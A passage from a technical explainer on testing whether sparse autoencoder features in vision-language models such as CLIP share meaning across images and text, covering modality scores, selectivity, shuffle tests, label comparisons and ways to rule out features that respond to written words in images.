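Setting a minimum number of firings in advance keeps the least reliable ratios, those computed from very few firings, out of a histogram. The minimum should apply to the total across images and text. Requiring, say, 50 firings in each modality would remove the features that respond to only one.

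### The distribution in four models

Papadimitriou and colleagues computed the modality score for every feature in SAEs trained on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, a model trained to predict images and text piece by piece. They normalized the 600,000 COCO vectors and used a variant of TopK in the SAEs that keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

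In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group of features around 0.5. When the researchers weighted each feature by its energy (its average activation), the pattern became much stronger, and almost all the energy was in features nearly exclusive to images or to text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same two peaks for standard SAEs, although the new type of SAE it introduces has a flatter distribution.

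Incomplete captions are unlikely to explain peaks this extreme. A perfect dog feature that fires equally strongly in both modalities would reach 0.95 only if no more than one in 19 captions of dog photographs mentioned the dog. Thresholding inside the SAE probably accounts for some of the extreme scores, and rare features may account for others.

Weighting by energy largely removes the rare features. In the dictionaries for SigLIP2, the 512 most energetic features out of 4,096 account for about 99 percent of all activation. The other 3,584 make up seven-eighths of an unweighted histogram but only about 1 percent of a weighted one, so the two histograms mostly describe different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many low-energy features represent coherent but uncommon things, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while high-energy features represent common ones, such as "red"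 or "two women". They advise caution about the rare features because they often don't reappear when a new SAE is trained. The two peaks also appear in the weighted histogram, so rare features can't be the main explanation for them.

But weighting introduces its own distortion, because the most energetic features may represent the modality gap instead of a concept. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that features whose directions separate images from text almost perfectly tend to have very high energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues examined such features in their own dictionaries. In one dictionary, the high-energy text features have an average cosine of about 0.96 with one another and never fire at the same time, but as a group they fire on 46 percent of all inputs. Since half of the inputs are texts, one of these features is active on about nine texts in ten. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that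 the features are small variations on a single offset that marks an input as text.

A dictionary could have 99 balanced features, each with an average activation of 0.01, and one feature with an average activation of 0.99 that fires on every image and on no text. Then 99 percent of its features would be balanced, but half of its energy would be exclusive to images.

Counting features therefore measures what the dictionary contains, while weighting them by energy measures which features contribute most to the reconstructions. Neither measures what fraction of the model's concepts text and images share, because one concept may occupy several features and some features represent no concept. At most, the four-model result shows that standard SAEs reconstruct images and text mostly with different features. It would be useful to add a third histogram that weights features by energy but excludes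 those that fire on nearly every input of one modality.

### Where to draw the line

To count bimodal features, researchers have to turn a continuous score into categories. Dhimoïla and colleagues call a feature bimodal if its squared modality score lies between 0.05 and 0.95. This definition is generous, because a feature at the upper limit has 19 times as much energy on images as on text. If it fires equally often on both, its activations are √19, or about 4.4, times as strong on images, and its ordinary modality score is only 0.81. The same 0.95 cutoff applied to plain averages would still count features with ordinary scores between 0.81 and 0.95 as bimodal, so the squared version is stricter when a feature's activations differ in strength rather than frequency.

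They chose the cutoff by checking which features were active together on matching images and captions. As the cutoff moves towards 0.5, more features count as unimodal. The "image-only" label becomes too loose when pairs of "image-only" features begin to link images to their captions, because at least one feature in each pair must also fire on captions. The exact cutoff made little difference to their results, because most scores in their dictionaries were close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Other dictionaries may have more scores in between, so it is worth repeating the count with several cutoffs.

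Yan and colleagues set their limits relative to the other features. They take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the Modality Dominance Scores, and sort the features as follows:

- language-dominant if R(d) < μ − σ
- cross-modal if μ − σ < R(d) < μ + σ
- vision-dominant if R(d) > μ + σ

A feature's label therefore depends on the other features in the dictionary. If the scores formed a narrow bell curve around 0.50, about 16 percent of the features would count as vision-dominant even if none scored above 0.52. The rule does even worse when scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose 70 percent of features score 1 and 30 percent score 0. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the "cross-modal" range runs from 0.24 to 1.16 and includes every image-only feature. A fixed range, such as 0.05 to 0.95 or a stricter 0.2 to 0.8, avoids both problems.

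With this rule, Yan and colleagues obtained the following percentages on about 15,000 CC3M pairs:

| | Language-dominant | Cross-modal | Vision-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.5 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| DeCLIP | 17.3 | 64.5 | 18.3 |
| CLIP + NCL | 12.1 | 73.9 | 14.0 |
| CLIP + SAE | 19.7 | 34.4 | 45.9 |

The published figures for CLIP add up to slightly more than 100. DeCLIP is a version of CLIP with additional training on images alone and text alone. NCL adds a small network on top of CLIP, and this network's outputs can't be negative, which makes them sparser. The first two rows describe the models' own output coordinates, and the last two describe learned features.

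The table suggests that the SAE's scores are less concentrated around their mean than those of CLIP's own coordinates. It does not show that 82 percent of CLIP's coordinates are shared between text and images, because a bell curve would put 68 percent of them in the middle category wherever its centre was. The SAE's 34 percent does not contradict the finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues that most features are nearly exclusive to one modality, since the two studies use different scores and different limits.

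### Testing the categories

Yan and colleagues tested whether their categories mean anything by removing coordinates from a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14. They set all coordinates in one category to zero, trained a simple classifier on what remained, and measured its accuracy on images and texts from COCO. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random coordinates. If the categories are right, removing vision-dominant coordinates should do the most damage to image classification, and removing language-dominant ones should do the most damage to text classification. These are the accuracies in percent:

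| Coordinates removed | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| 426 vision-dominant | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| 426 random | 75.7 | 69.4 |
| 554 language-dominant | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| 554 random | 75.6 | 69.3 |

All the differences go in the expected direction, but each category differs from its random control by at most one percentage point. The appendix mentions five runs per experiment and relative standard deviations below 3 percent, a limit too loose to rule out chance for gaps this small.

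The coordinate counts are also puzzling. The paper describes cross-modal features as the majority, but only 44 of the 1,024 coordinates are cross-modal, while 426 are vision-dominant and 554 are language-dominant. The standard-deviation rule can't produce these counts. If 554 coordinates lie more than σ below the mean, the other coordinates must lie above it by a combined total of more than 554σ. The 44 cross-modal coordinates can contribute at most 44σ, so the 426 vision-dominant ones must average at least 1.2σ above the mean. The average squared deviation would then be at least (554 + 426 × 1.2²)/1,024, or about 1.14, times σ², but by definition it equals σ². The removal test must therefore have used a different sorting rule, so it provides little support for the categories in the table of percentages.

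In a second test, Yan and colleagues took the 20 images and the 20 texts that most activated each feature, and used separate image and text encoders to measure how similar the examples were to one another, compared with random ones. The top images of vision-dominant features should be more alike than those of language-dominant features, and the reverse should hold for texts. CLIP's own coordinates showed neither pattern. The learned features showed both, with relative advantages of 0.210 (NCL) and 0.146 (SAE) for texts, but only 0.043 and 0.005 for images. For learned features, the test therefore gives the categories some support on text and much less on images.

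### Scores for the four example features

Suppose the four invented features have these average activations over the 200 photos and 200 sentences of the matched set (all numbers are illustrative):

| Feature | Photos | Sentences | Modality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dogs in both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B: dogs in photos, tax law in text | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C: the word "dog" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
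| D: dogs in photos only | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Only D counts as specific to one modality by this score, and even D would narrowly qualify as bimodal if the limits were 0.05 and 0.95. Its text counterpart would be a separate text feature in the dictionary, with nothing to connect the two. A and C are equally far from 0.5, although A responds to dogs and C to a word. B has a perfectly balanced score of 0.50, even though the photos and sentences that activate it share no concept.

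## Testing whether the feature means the same thing in both modalities

The modality score can't distinguish feature B from feature A because it doesn't measure what the inputs contain. Researchers can get that information from labelled examples, image-caption pairs, a second model's similarity scores, or written descriptions of what activates the feature.

### Selectivity on a matched concept set

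The matched concept set allows the most direct test. For each modality separately, the researcher computes

selectivity = hit rate − false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of dog inputs on which the feature fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other inputs on which it fires. A selectivity of 1 means that the feature fires on every dog input and on nothing else, and 0 means that it fires equally often with and without a dog. These are illustrative results for A and B:

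| | Dog photos | Other photos | Selectivity on photos | Dog sentences | Other sentences | Selectivity on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 80% | 4% | 0.76 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 4% | 5% | −0.01 |

The figure to report is that of the weaker modality, which is 0.76 for A and −0.01 for B. Averaging the two modalities would give B a selectivity of 0.42, as if it were a mediocre dog feature in both. (B's average activation on sentences equals its average on photos only because a handful of sentences about tax law activate it very strongly.)

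With 100 inputs in each group, A's 95 percent interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.92 on photos and 0.67 to 0.85 on sentences. The 0.09 difference between photos and sentences could easily be due to chance, so we can't conclude that A is worse at detecting dogs in text.

Feature D would also fail this test, even though its text counterpart detects dogs in sentences. Low selectivity in one modality therefore counts against the feature but not against the dictionary.

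Selectivity treats a feature as either on or off. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also uses the strength of the activation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dog input has a higher activation than a randomly chosen non-dog input, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a feature fires strongly on 90 percent of dog photos and weakly on 60 percent of other photos. Its selectivity is only 0.30, but its AUC is

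0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.92

The first term covers pairs in which only the dog photo activates the feature, the second covers pairs in which both photos do but the dog photo activates it more strongly, and the third covers pairs in which neither does. Both measures are needed to show that strong activations of this feature mean "dog" but weak ones don't. The AUC adds little for a feature that rarely fires by mistake. For example, A's AUC on photos must lie between 0.90 and 0.95 regardless of activation strengths, because both photos activate A in only 4.5 percent of the pairs.

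A feature can score well on either measure by detecting something that often appears with dogs, instead of dogs. Suppose 70 of the 100 dog photos and 5 of the other photos show a leash. Suppose also that 60 of the dog sentences and 3 of the other sentences mention one. A feature that detects leashes perfectly and ignores dogs would have a selectivity of 0.65 on photos and 0.57 on sentences, so it would look like a decent dog feature. To check for this, the researcher can split the positives into dogs with and without a leash, and add more leashes without dogs to the negatives. The leash feature would never fire on the 30 dog photos without a leash.

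The dictionary itself can also mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an artificial model with five known concepts and an SAE that allows slightly too few active features per input (1.8 on average, when the data contain 2). When one concept tended to occur with the other four, the SAE features for those four also contained part of its direction. They contained more of it as the correlation rose, and none when there was no correlation. A dog feature that fires weakly on a leash with no dog present may therefore contain part of the leash direction, and the mixture could differ between photos and text because photos often show leashes that captions don't mention.

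### Correlation across caption pairs

A matched set tests one concept at a time. To test a whole dictionary, researchers can instead correlate each feature's activations on images with its activations on those images' captions.

Some captions of dog photographs don't mention the dog, so this correlation is below 1 even for a perfect dog feature. If the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 images and on the captions of 60 of those 100, r is about 0.77. A feature like B might fire on 100 dog photographs and on 100 captions of other images. Its correlation is (0 − 0.01²)/(0.01 × 0.99), or about −0.01, even though its modality score is 0.50.

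To estimate the correlation expected by chance, the researcher shuffles the captions among the images many times and recomputes r each time. Shuffling breaks the pairing between images and captions but leaves the feature's activations in each modality unchanged. If k of N shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). In COCO, each photograph has several captions, which have to be moved together.

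Dictionaries contain so many features that many will appear to pass the test by chance. Kaushik and colleagues used 8,192 features for CLIP. If none of them linked images to captions, about 410 would still have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of features, which lowers it to about 0.000006. Reaching a p-value that small takes about 164,000 shuffles.

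The researcher can reduce computation by applying each shuffle to all features at once and recording only the highest correlation in the dictionary. After 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima can serve as the limit for every feature.

Rare features can ruin this method. Suppose 1,000 of the features each fire on exactly one image and one caption. In any shuffle, each feature's image and caption have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being paired, which would give that feature a correlation of 1. This happens to at least one feature in about 9.5 percent of shuffles, so the limit rises to 1 and no feature can exceed it. Setting a minimum number of firings in each modality prevents this. Features below the minimum are untested rather than failed. If a few false positives are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable alternative. It limits the expected share of false positives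 among the features that pass, usually to 5 percent.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a shuffled comparison of this kind for sparse features from different models. The real correlations clearly came from a different distribution than the shuffled ones. This shows that some features in the two dictionaries are related, but not which ones.

A single feature can also pass the test with a weak correlation. Suppose a feature fires on 100 images and 60 captions, but on both the image and its caption in only 10 pairs. Chance would produce 0.6 such pairs on average, and the probability of 10 or more is about one in a billion. The feature passes even the Bonferroni limit, but its correlation r is only 0.12. Reports should therefore include r as well as the p-value.

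Shuffling can't distinguish a shared concept from two different concepts that often occur together. For example, a feature might fire on dogs in images but on leashes in text. If 30 captions of the 100 dog photographs mention a leash, and 5 other captions do, the feature's correlation between images and captions is about 0.50. Shuffling removes this correlation just as it would for a feature that fires on dogs in both, so the feature passes. Detecting the mismatch requires sentences that mention a dog without a leash, or a leash without a dog.

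The same calculation can link an image feature to a separate text feature, which is how Lee and colleagues found their two baseball features.

### The multimodal monosemanticity score

Kaushik and colleagues avoid both labels and caption pairs. A monosemantic feature is one that responds to a single concept, and their multimodal monosemanticity score measures whether the images and the texts that activate a feature resemble one another. It has five steps:

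1. In a validation set that the SAE has not seen, collect every image and every text on which the feature fires, along with the activations.
2. Use a separate dual encoder to compute the cosine similarity between each of these images and each of these texts.
3. For each image and text, multiply the two activations to get a weight.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. Multiply each similarity by its weight and add up the results.

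Here is an illustrative feature that fires on two images and two texts:

| | Text 1, activation 2 | Text 2, activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Image 1, activation 3** | Similarity 0.30, weight 6/12 | Similarity 0.12, weight 3/12 |
| **Image 2, activation 1** | Similarity 0.18, weight 2/12 | Similarity 0.12, weight 1/12 |

The score is 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.22. This is higher than the plain average of the four similarities, 0.18, so the inputs that activate the feature most strongly are also the most alike.

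Because each weight is a product of two activations, the score equals the dot product of the activation-weighted average of the normalized image vectors and the same average for the texts. This makes the score quick to compute, but it also lets very different features get the same score. Suppose the separate encoder gives matching images and texts a similarity of 0.30 and unrelated ones 0.10. A feature that fires equally on dogs and cars in both modalities would score 0.20, and so would a feature whose images and texts are all loosely related, with a similarity of 0.20 for every pair.

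B would score 0.10. A score of exactly zero usually means the feature never fires in one of the modalities. Kaushik and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign that a feature is multimodal to some degree, but with most encoders the average similarity between unrelated images and texts isn't exactly zero. To correct for this, the researcher reassigns the feature's activations to random images and random texts, recomputes the score as a baseline, and checks how far the real score exceeds it.

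The baseline depends heavily on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. The paper also uses each encoder to score the same SAE features with an older, image-only metric. CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than chance with another.

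The image-only score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). It rescales each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, then compares the images that activate the feature with one another, again weighting each pair by the product of its activations. The printed formula divides the weighted sum of similarities by the total number of image pairs, which gives about 0.00008 for a feature that fires at full strength on 10 of 1,000 images with a pairwise similarity of 0.9. But the paper reports a score of 0.9 for a feature that fires on close-ups of koalas, so the published values presumably use the total weight as the divisor. Kaushik and colleagues explicitly divide by the total weight.

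Pach and colleagues also checked their score against human opinion. In 1,000 questions, they showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 93.5 percent when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 percent, barely better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. Small differences in score between features are therefore not worth interpreting. The study did not compare images with texts, so these percentages may not apply to such comparisons.

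The multimodal score also needs a different encoder, because Pach and colleagues used DINOv2, which handles only images. Comparing an image with a text requires a dual encoder, and dual encoders have a modality gap of their own. This gap alone may make image–text similarities lower than image–image similarities, so comparing a feature's image–text score with its image–image score is not very informative. A second dual encoder may also share the first one's mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues studied features of one CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and measured similarity with another (RN-50). If both models place sentences about leashes close to photographs of dogs, a feature that responds to both will still score well.

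Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second encoder. For each pair of images that activate a feature, they divide the number of features active on both images by the number active on either, then average the results. This works for images but would be misleading across modalities. Suppose 32 features are active on a dog photo and 32 on a dog sentence, and the dog feature is the only one in common. Even if that feature identified dogs perfectly in both modalities, the pair would score only 1/63, or about 0.016, because the other features each respond to only one modality.

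Kaushik and colleagues tested SAEs on 10,000 image–caption pairs from CC3M. In a standard SAE, a large proportion of features did not fire across modalities and so had no positive image–text score. Two SAEs trained to use the same features for an image and its caption had many more features with high scores. The results were similar on 10,000 COCO pairs.

For COCO, they also counted how many of the standard SAE's 8,192 features fired at least once in each modality. Of these, 5,364 fired on both images and texts, 2,118 only on images, 652 only on texts, and 58 on neither. If firing at least once in each modality were enough to call a feature multimodal, 65 percent of this dictionary would qualify, and so would B.

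### Comparing separate labels

Written labels make it easier to see what a feature responds to. A researcher, or more often a language model, looks at the images that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common. Another labeller does the same for texts, and the researcher compares the two descriptions. B would pass the test by Yan and colleagues, since its top images resemble one another and so do its top texts, but comparing the labels would show that the feature means something different in each modality.

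Real dictionaries contain features like B. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) labelled features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model. One fired on pugs in images and on the word "umpire" in text. Another fired on city skylines with lettering in images and on descriptions of Pomeranians in text.

Such mismatches were common. At the fifth layer, 77 percent of the labelled features in a standard SAE had a label for both modalities, but the two labels were consistent for only 29 percent of these, or about 23 percent of all labelled features. Across the four layers that Liao and colleagues studied, consistency ranged from 29 to 33 percent for standard SAEs and from 32 to 37 percent for the version they designed to respond to coherent image regions.

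Some of the inconsistency may come from the labelling. Liao and colleagues masked everything in each image except the patches that activated the feature, had one model describe each masked image, and had a second model summarize the descriptions and compare the result with the text summary. One feature received the text label "Big Ben" and the image label "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". The labels plausibly describe the same thing, but a strict comparison of wording could count them as a mismatch. When a model had to find the common element in the masked images directly, it found none. This direct method produced a label in either modality for only 66.4 percent of features at the fifth layer, compared with 98.8 percent for the two-stage method.

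The result also depends on how similar two labels have to be. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, compared labels for features in LLaVA-NeXT with the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another dual encoder. They called a feature multimodal if both encoders gave its two labels a cosine similarity above a threshold. Of 249 features, these numbers passed:

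| Threshold | Features that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9% |

Lanza and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 as a compromise between coverage and consistency, but other thresholds could have given them any share between 9 and 90 percent. It would be better to set the threshold using pairs of labels that people have already judged to be the same or different in meaning.

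Their image and text labels were also not independent. To help the labelling model, they gave it the question and answer along with each image, and the image along with each highlighted text. A dog in the photograph could influence the label for the text, which makes agreement more likely even if the text activations have nothing to do with dogs. In a test of shared meaning, the model labelling one modality should see nothing from the other.

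Both studies worked from a feature's strongest examples (the top five in Lanza and colleagues' case), which can hide most of what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on 20 dog photos and at 1 on 1,980 photos of other things. Its top examples all show dogs, even though 99 percent of the photos that activate it show other things, and those photos account for 1,980 of its total activation of 2,180. Liao and colleagues selected their images even more narrowly, favouring those in which the active patches matched a coherent region, so the labeller was less likely to see images in which they didn't.

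Sampling examples from the whole range of activations shows more fairly what the feature responds to. The researcher can also check whether a label predicts activations on new inputs. Lanza and colleagues did this for their text labels by having a language model judge whether a label applied to random sentences, and obtained a score of 0.78. A stricter test of shared meaning would use the label from images to predict which sentences activate the feature, and the label from text to predict which images do. The image label "dogs" would not predict B's activations on sentences. Even this test might not distinguish a feature for dogs from one for leashes unless the new inputs include one without the other.

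### The matching rate

When a dictionary already has labels from text, researchers can check whether those labels fit images. Kravets and colleagues did this for the models they had trained to fit an SAE for text. For each image and layer, they took the three features with the highest activations on the image tokens and looked up their text labels. They then gave a language model the image and the labels, and counted a match if at least one label described something visible in the image. The matching rate is the share of images with a match.

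They evaluated 1,000 images. With the DINOv2 image encoder and Gemma-2-2B, the smallest language model tested, their training roughly tripled the model's matching rate on average. The rate was 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings, clipart images and infographics, which are quite different from the mostly photographic training data, so the labels fit more than one style of image. Without the special training, Gemma's matching rate rose gradually in later layers, while a Llama model's rate stayed low throughout. The high rates come from models trained for this purpose, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary multimodal language model.

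The test is generous because only one of the three labels has to match. If each label described something common, such as people or buildings, and had a 20 percent chance of fitting a random image, at least one of the three would fit 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of the time. Pairing the same labels with other images would measure the actual chance rate. The tripling is more informative than the 0.63 because the same rule applies to both models, though a model whose top features have broader labels would still have an advantage.

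The matching rate also doesn't account for where a feature fires, so a "cat" feature that fires most strongly on the background still counts as a match if a cat appears elsewhere in the picture. Kravets and colleagues tested the link further by using text features to steer the model's output about images.

The matching rate doesn't show how often a single feature misses images of its concept. If a dog feature is among the top three on 10 photos and all 10 show dogs, all 10 count as matches. But the feature may have been inactive on 90 other dog photos, where labels such as "grass" or "sofa" matched instead.

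## Ruling out writing inside images

Many photographs contain writing, and image encoders can often recognize it. A feature can therefore fire on the typed word "dog" and on photos of mugs, signs and posters with "dog" written on them, without responding to dogs at all. Feature C, for example, links typed words to rendered text (writing that appears as pixels in an image). This is a real finding about the model, but it is a link between two forms of language rather than between language and what dogs look like.

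The earlier tests can miss the difference between a feature that responds to dogs and one, like C, that responds to the written word "dog". If many of the dog photos contain the word, C will have positive selectivity on photos as well as on sentences. It may also get a high multimodal monosemanticity score, because the second encoder can detect the same writing. A labelling model may describe C's top images as "dog" for the same reason.

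### How well image encoders read

Goh and colleagues had already found CLIP neurons that fire on images of words. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP can read words it has never seen. They made images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 strings of random letters, then used CLIP to match each image to its typed string. CLIP chose the right string for 76 percent of the real words and 62 percent of the random strings. Guessing would succeed about once in 20,000 tries. CLIP had probably never seen most of the random strings, so it must represent spelling to some extent, as well as familiar words.

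They also tested whether the image encoder connects a written word with the look of the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched photographs to images of the written class names, such as a photograph of a playground to an image of the word "playground". The match was correct for 16 percent of photographs from 365 kinds of scene and 11 percent from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with about 0.3 and 0.1 percent by chance. With typed class names and the text encoder, the figures were 37 and 57 percent. CLIP's image encoder therefore connects written words with visual content, but much more weakly than the image and text encoders together connect typed words with visual content.

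To separate CLIP's ability to read words from its ability to recognize objects, Materzyńska and her co-authors trained projections that keep some directions in its 512-dimensional vectors and discard the rest. A projection to 64 dimensions raised accuracy at matching written to typed words from 76 to 92 percent and left CLIP almost unable to classify photographs. Another projection, to 256 dimensions, reduced word-matching accuracy to about 1 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 57 to 50 percent. Most of the information about spelling therefore lies in different directions from most of the information about objects, so a dictionary could plausibly have separate features for them.

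In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located where in the network reading appears. The image encoders they studied cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a token, and add a class token that gathers information from the patches and becomes the vector for the whole image. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph in a 100-class collection. At every layer, they trained two linear probes (simple classifiers) on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word.

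At the final layer, the word probe was more than 99 percent accurate in all the OpenCLIP models tested, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, whereas the object probe improved gradually. In ViT-B, the rise came only after the layers with attention heads that attend mostly to writing. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens.) A dictionary trained on an early layer may therefore lack a feature like C even if a dictionary trained on the same model's last layer has one.

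The probe could have reached 99 percent by using the overall shapes of the words, because it only had to tell 100 clearly printed class names apart. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information. Hufe and colleagues tested this by changing how strongly certain heads attended to the patches. The more these heads attended to the patches, the more likely a misleading word was to determine CLIP's answer.

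Sparse dictionaries contain features for writing too. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found features whose top images had words on them, and suppressing such features made CLIP more accurate on photos with misleading words. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last layer of several CLIP models and found hundreds of features with unexpected meanings, some connected to writing and others to ambiguous words.

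Their method looks for features that matter to CLIP's answer but fit none of the expected labels well. To label a feature, it averages the vectors of the feature's top images in a second dual encoder, MobileCLIP, and finds the closest class name. The method could miss C, because MobileCLIP might read the word "dog" in the images and give C a well-fitting label.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports features in multimodal language models that fire on writing in images. The researchers selected these features with prompts such as "What does the sign say?", so some features may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. The evidence that the features respond to writing consists of examples rather than rates.

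### Scoring features by their response to writing

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measure how much of a feature's support comes from patches with writing. They shrink each photo by 20 percent along one side and print a random word in the free strip, so they know where the writing is. Their dictionary has separate features for each attention head.

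A head gives the class token a weighted sum of the vectors from all tokens. Let aⱼ be the weight of token j, and gⱼ the amount of the feature in that token's vector (its dot product with the feature's encoder vector). The head's total contribution to the feature is

b = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

and the attribution of token j is

aⱼ(gⱼ − b)

This is positive if paying more attention to token j would strengthen the feature. The researchers set negative attributions to zero, then compute the average T over patches with writing and the average O over all other patches. The normalized Text Attribution Score (nTAS) is

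nTAS = T / (T + O)

A score of 1 means all the support comes from writing, 0 means none does, and 0.5 means the average patch with writing contributes as much as the average patch without it.

Suppose a word covers one patch with a weight of 0.4 and g = 2.0. Four other patches have weights of 0.15 each, and their values of g are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the class token gets no weight, b is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25. The word's attribution is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Only one other patch has a positive attribution, 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, so the average over the four is about 0.009. The nTAS is then 0.30/0.309, or about 0.97.

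Across five CLIP models, the published example features for writing score 0.92 to 0.99, and those for objects score about 0.07 to 0.17. Liu and colleagues chose these examples from the two ends of the range, so they don't show that the whole dictionary splits into two groups.

Their second measure, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature. It tends to be low for features that respond to writing, because a menu, a watermark and a book cover may have little else in common. Liu and colleagues used the score to select attention heads, then muted them by redirecting the class token's attention away from the image patches. Across the five models, this raised average accuracy on photos with a wrong class name added from 57.7 to 75.3 percent, and lowered it on ordinary photos by 1.0 point from 81.5 percent. Muting the same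 number of randomly chosen heads was much less effective. The average change in accuracy on photos with a wrong class name then ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model.

The Clarity Score fails for features like C. When the researchers added 100 different words to photos, many of the features that fired on writing preferred a single word. In one layer of the smallest model, 69 percent of them had the same word on at least half of their top ten images. CLIP recognizes the repeated word and rates the images as similar, so the feature gets a higher Clarity Score and looks more like an object feature. Measuring similarity with DINOv2 avoided this problem because DINOv2 was trained on images alone. A researcher could use it to check whether C's top images look alike.

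A high nTAS doesn't show that a feature recognizes a particular word. Liu and colleagues found that the heads ranked almost the same with scrambled letter shapes as with real words, with a correlation of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.79 in a larger one, ViT-H/14. In the smallest model, even a blank strip predicted which heads matter nearly as well as a word did, so some of its "writing" heads may simply respond to borders. Telling a feature for "dog" from one for letters or labels in general requires testing more inputs.

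In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group computed the nTAS without a dictionary by replacing the learned features with random directions and averaging the scores for each head. Muting the 15 highest-scoring heads in ViT-H/14 raised its accuracy on one set of photos with misleading words from 53.4 to 76.3 percent. So finding the heads that process writing doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. But the averaged score describes a whole head rather than a single feature, and a head that mostly handles writing could still contribute to a feature for dogs.

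### Removing photos with writing

To audit a single feature, the researcher first runs every photo through optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and transcribes writing in images. The researcher then sets aside every photo that contains writing, not just those with the word "dog", because "puppy", "beware" or the name of a breed might also activate the feature. The same rule has to apply to the photos without dogs, or the two groups will differ in how many shops and street scenes they contain.

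Suppose a new collection has 100 dog photos from the web, and 40 of them show the word "dog". These are illustrative results for C, with separate sets of 100 photos for the rows without writing:

| Photos | C fires on |
|---|---|
| Dog photos, unfiltered | 40% |
| Other photos, unfiltered | 5% |
| Dog photos without writing | 6% |
| Other photos without writing | 5% |
| Dog-free photos with the word "dog" | 92% |

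C's selectivity is 0.35 on the unfiltered photos, high enough to mistake it for a mediocre dog feature, but only 0.01 on the photos without writing. The word accounts for the whole difference. If C fires on 92 percent of the 40 photos with the word and 6 percent of the other 60, it should fire on about 40 percent overall (0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 6). Among photos without writing, feature A fires on 90 percent of those with dogs and 5 percent of the rest, so its selectivity remains 0.85.

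With 100 photos in each group, C's remaining difference of one percentage point has a 95 percent interval of about −5 to +7 points, so the test rules out a strong response to dogs but not a very weak one.

OCR also misses some writing, especially if it is small, blurred, handwritten or curved around an object. If it misses 4 of the 40 photos with the word, the "clean" dog photos will include 60 without the word and 4 with it. C would fire on (60 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.92)/64, or about 11 percent of them, and would again seem to respond slightly to dogs. The filtered photos are therefore worth checking by eye. The check should include photos on which the feature is silent, because otherwise any of those that contain writing would stay in the set.

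The image encoder may not be able to read everything that OCR finds. Many encoders shrink a photo before processing it, which can make a small sign illegible. In Noever and Noever (2021), *Reading Isn't Believing*, a small "bike" written over a photo of a Ford Model T made CLIP less certain but didn't change its answer, while larger labels such as "oxcart" changed it. The paper has only single examples of this kind, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often these effects occur.

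### Crossing the object with the word

Filtering shows whether a feature responds to dogs without writing. To measure its response to the word as well, the researcher needs all four combinations of dog or no dog and word or no word. In ordinary photos the two tend to occur together, and this design separates them. Here are illustrative firing rates:

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, no writing | 90% | 6% |
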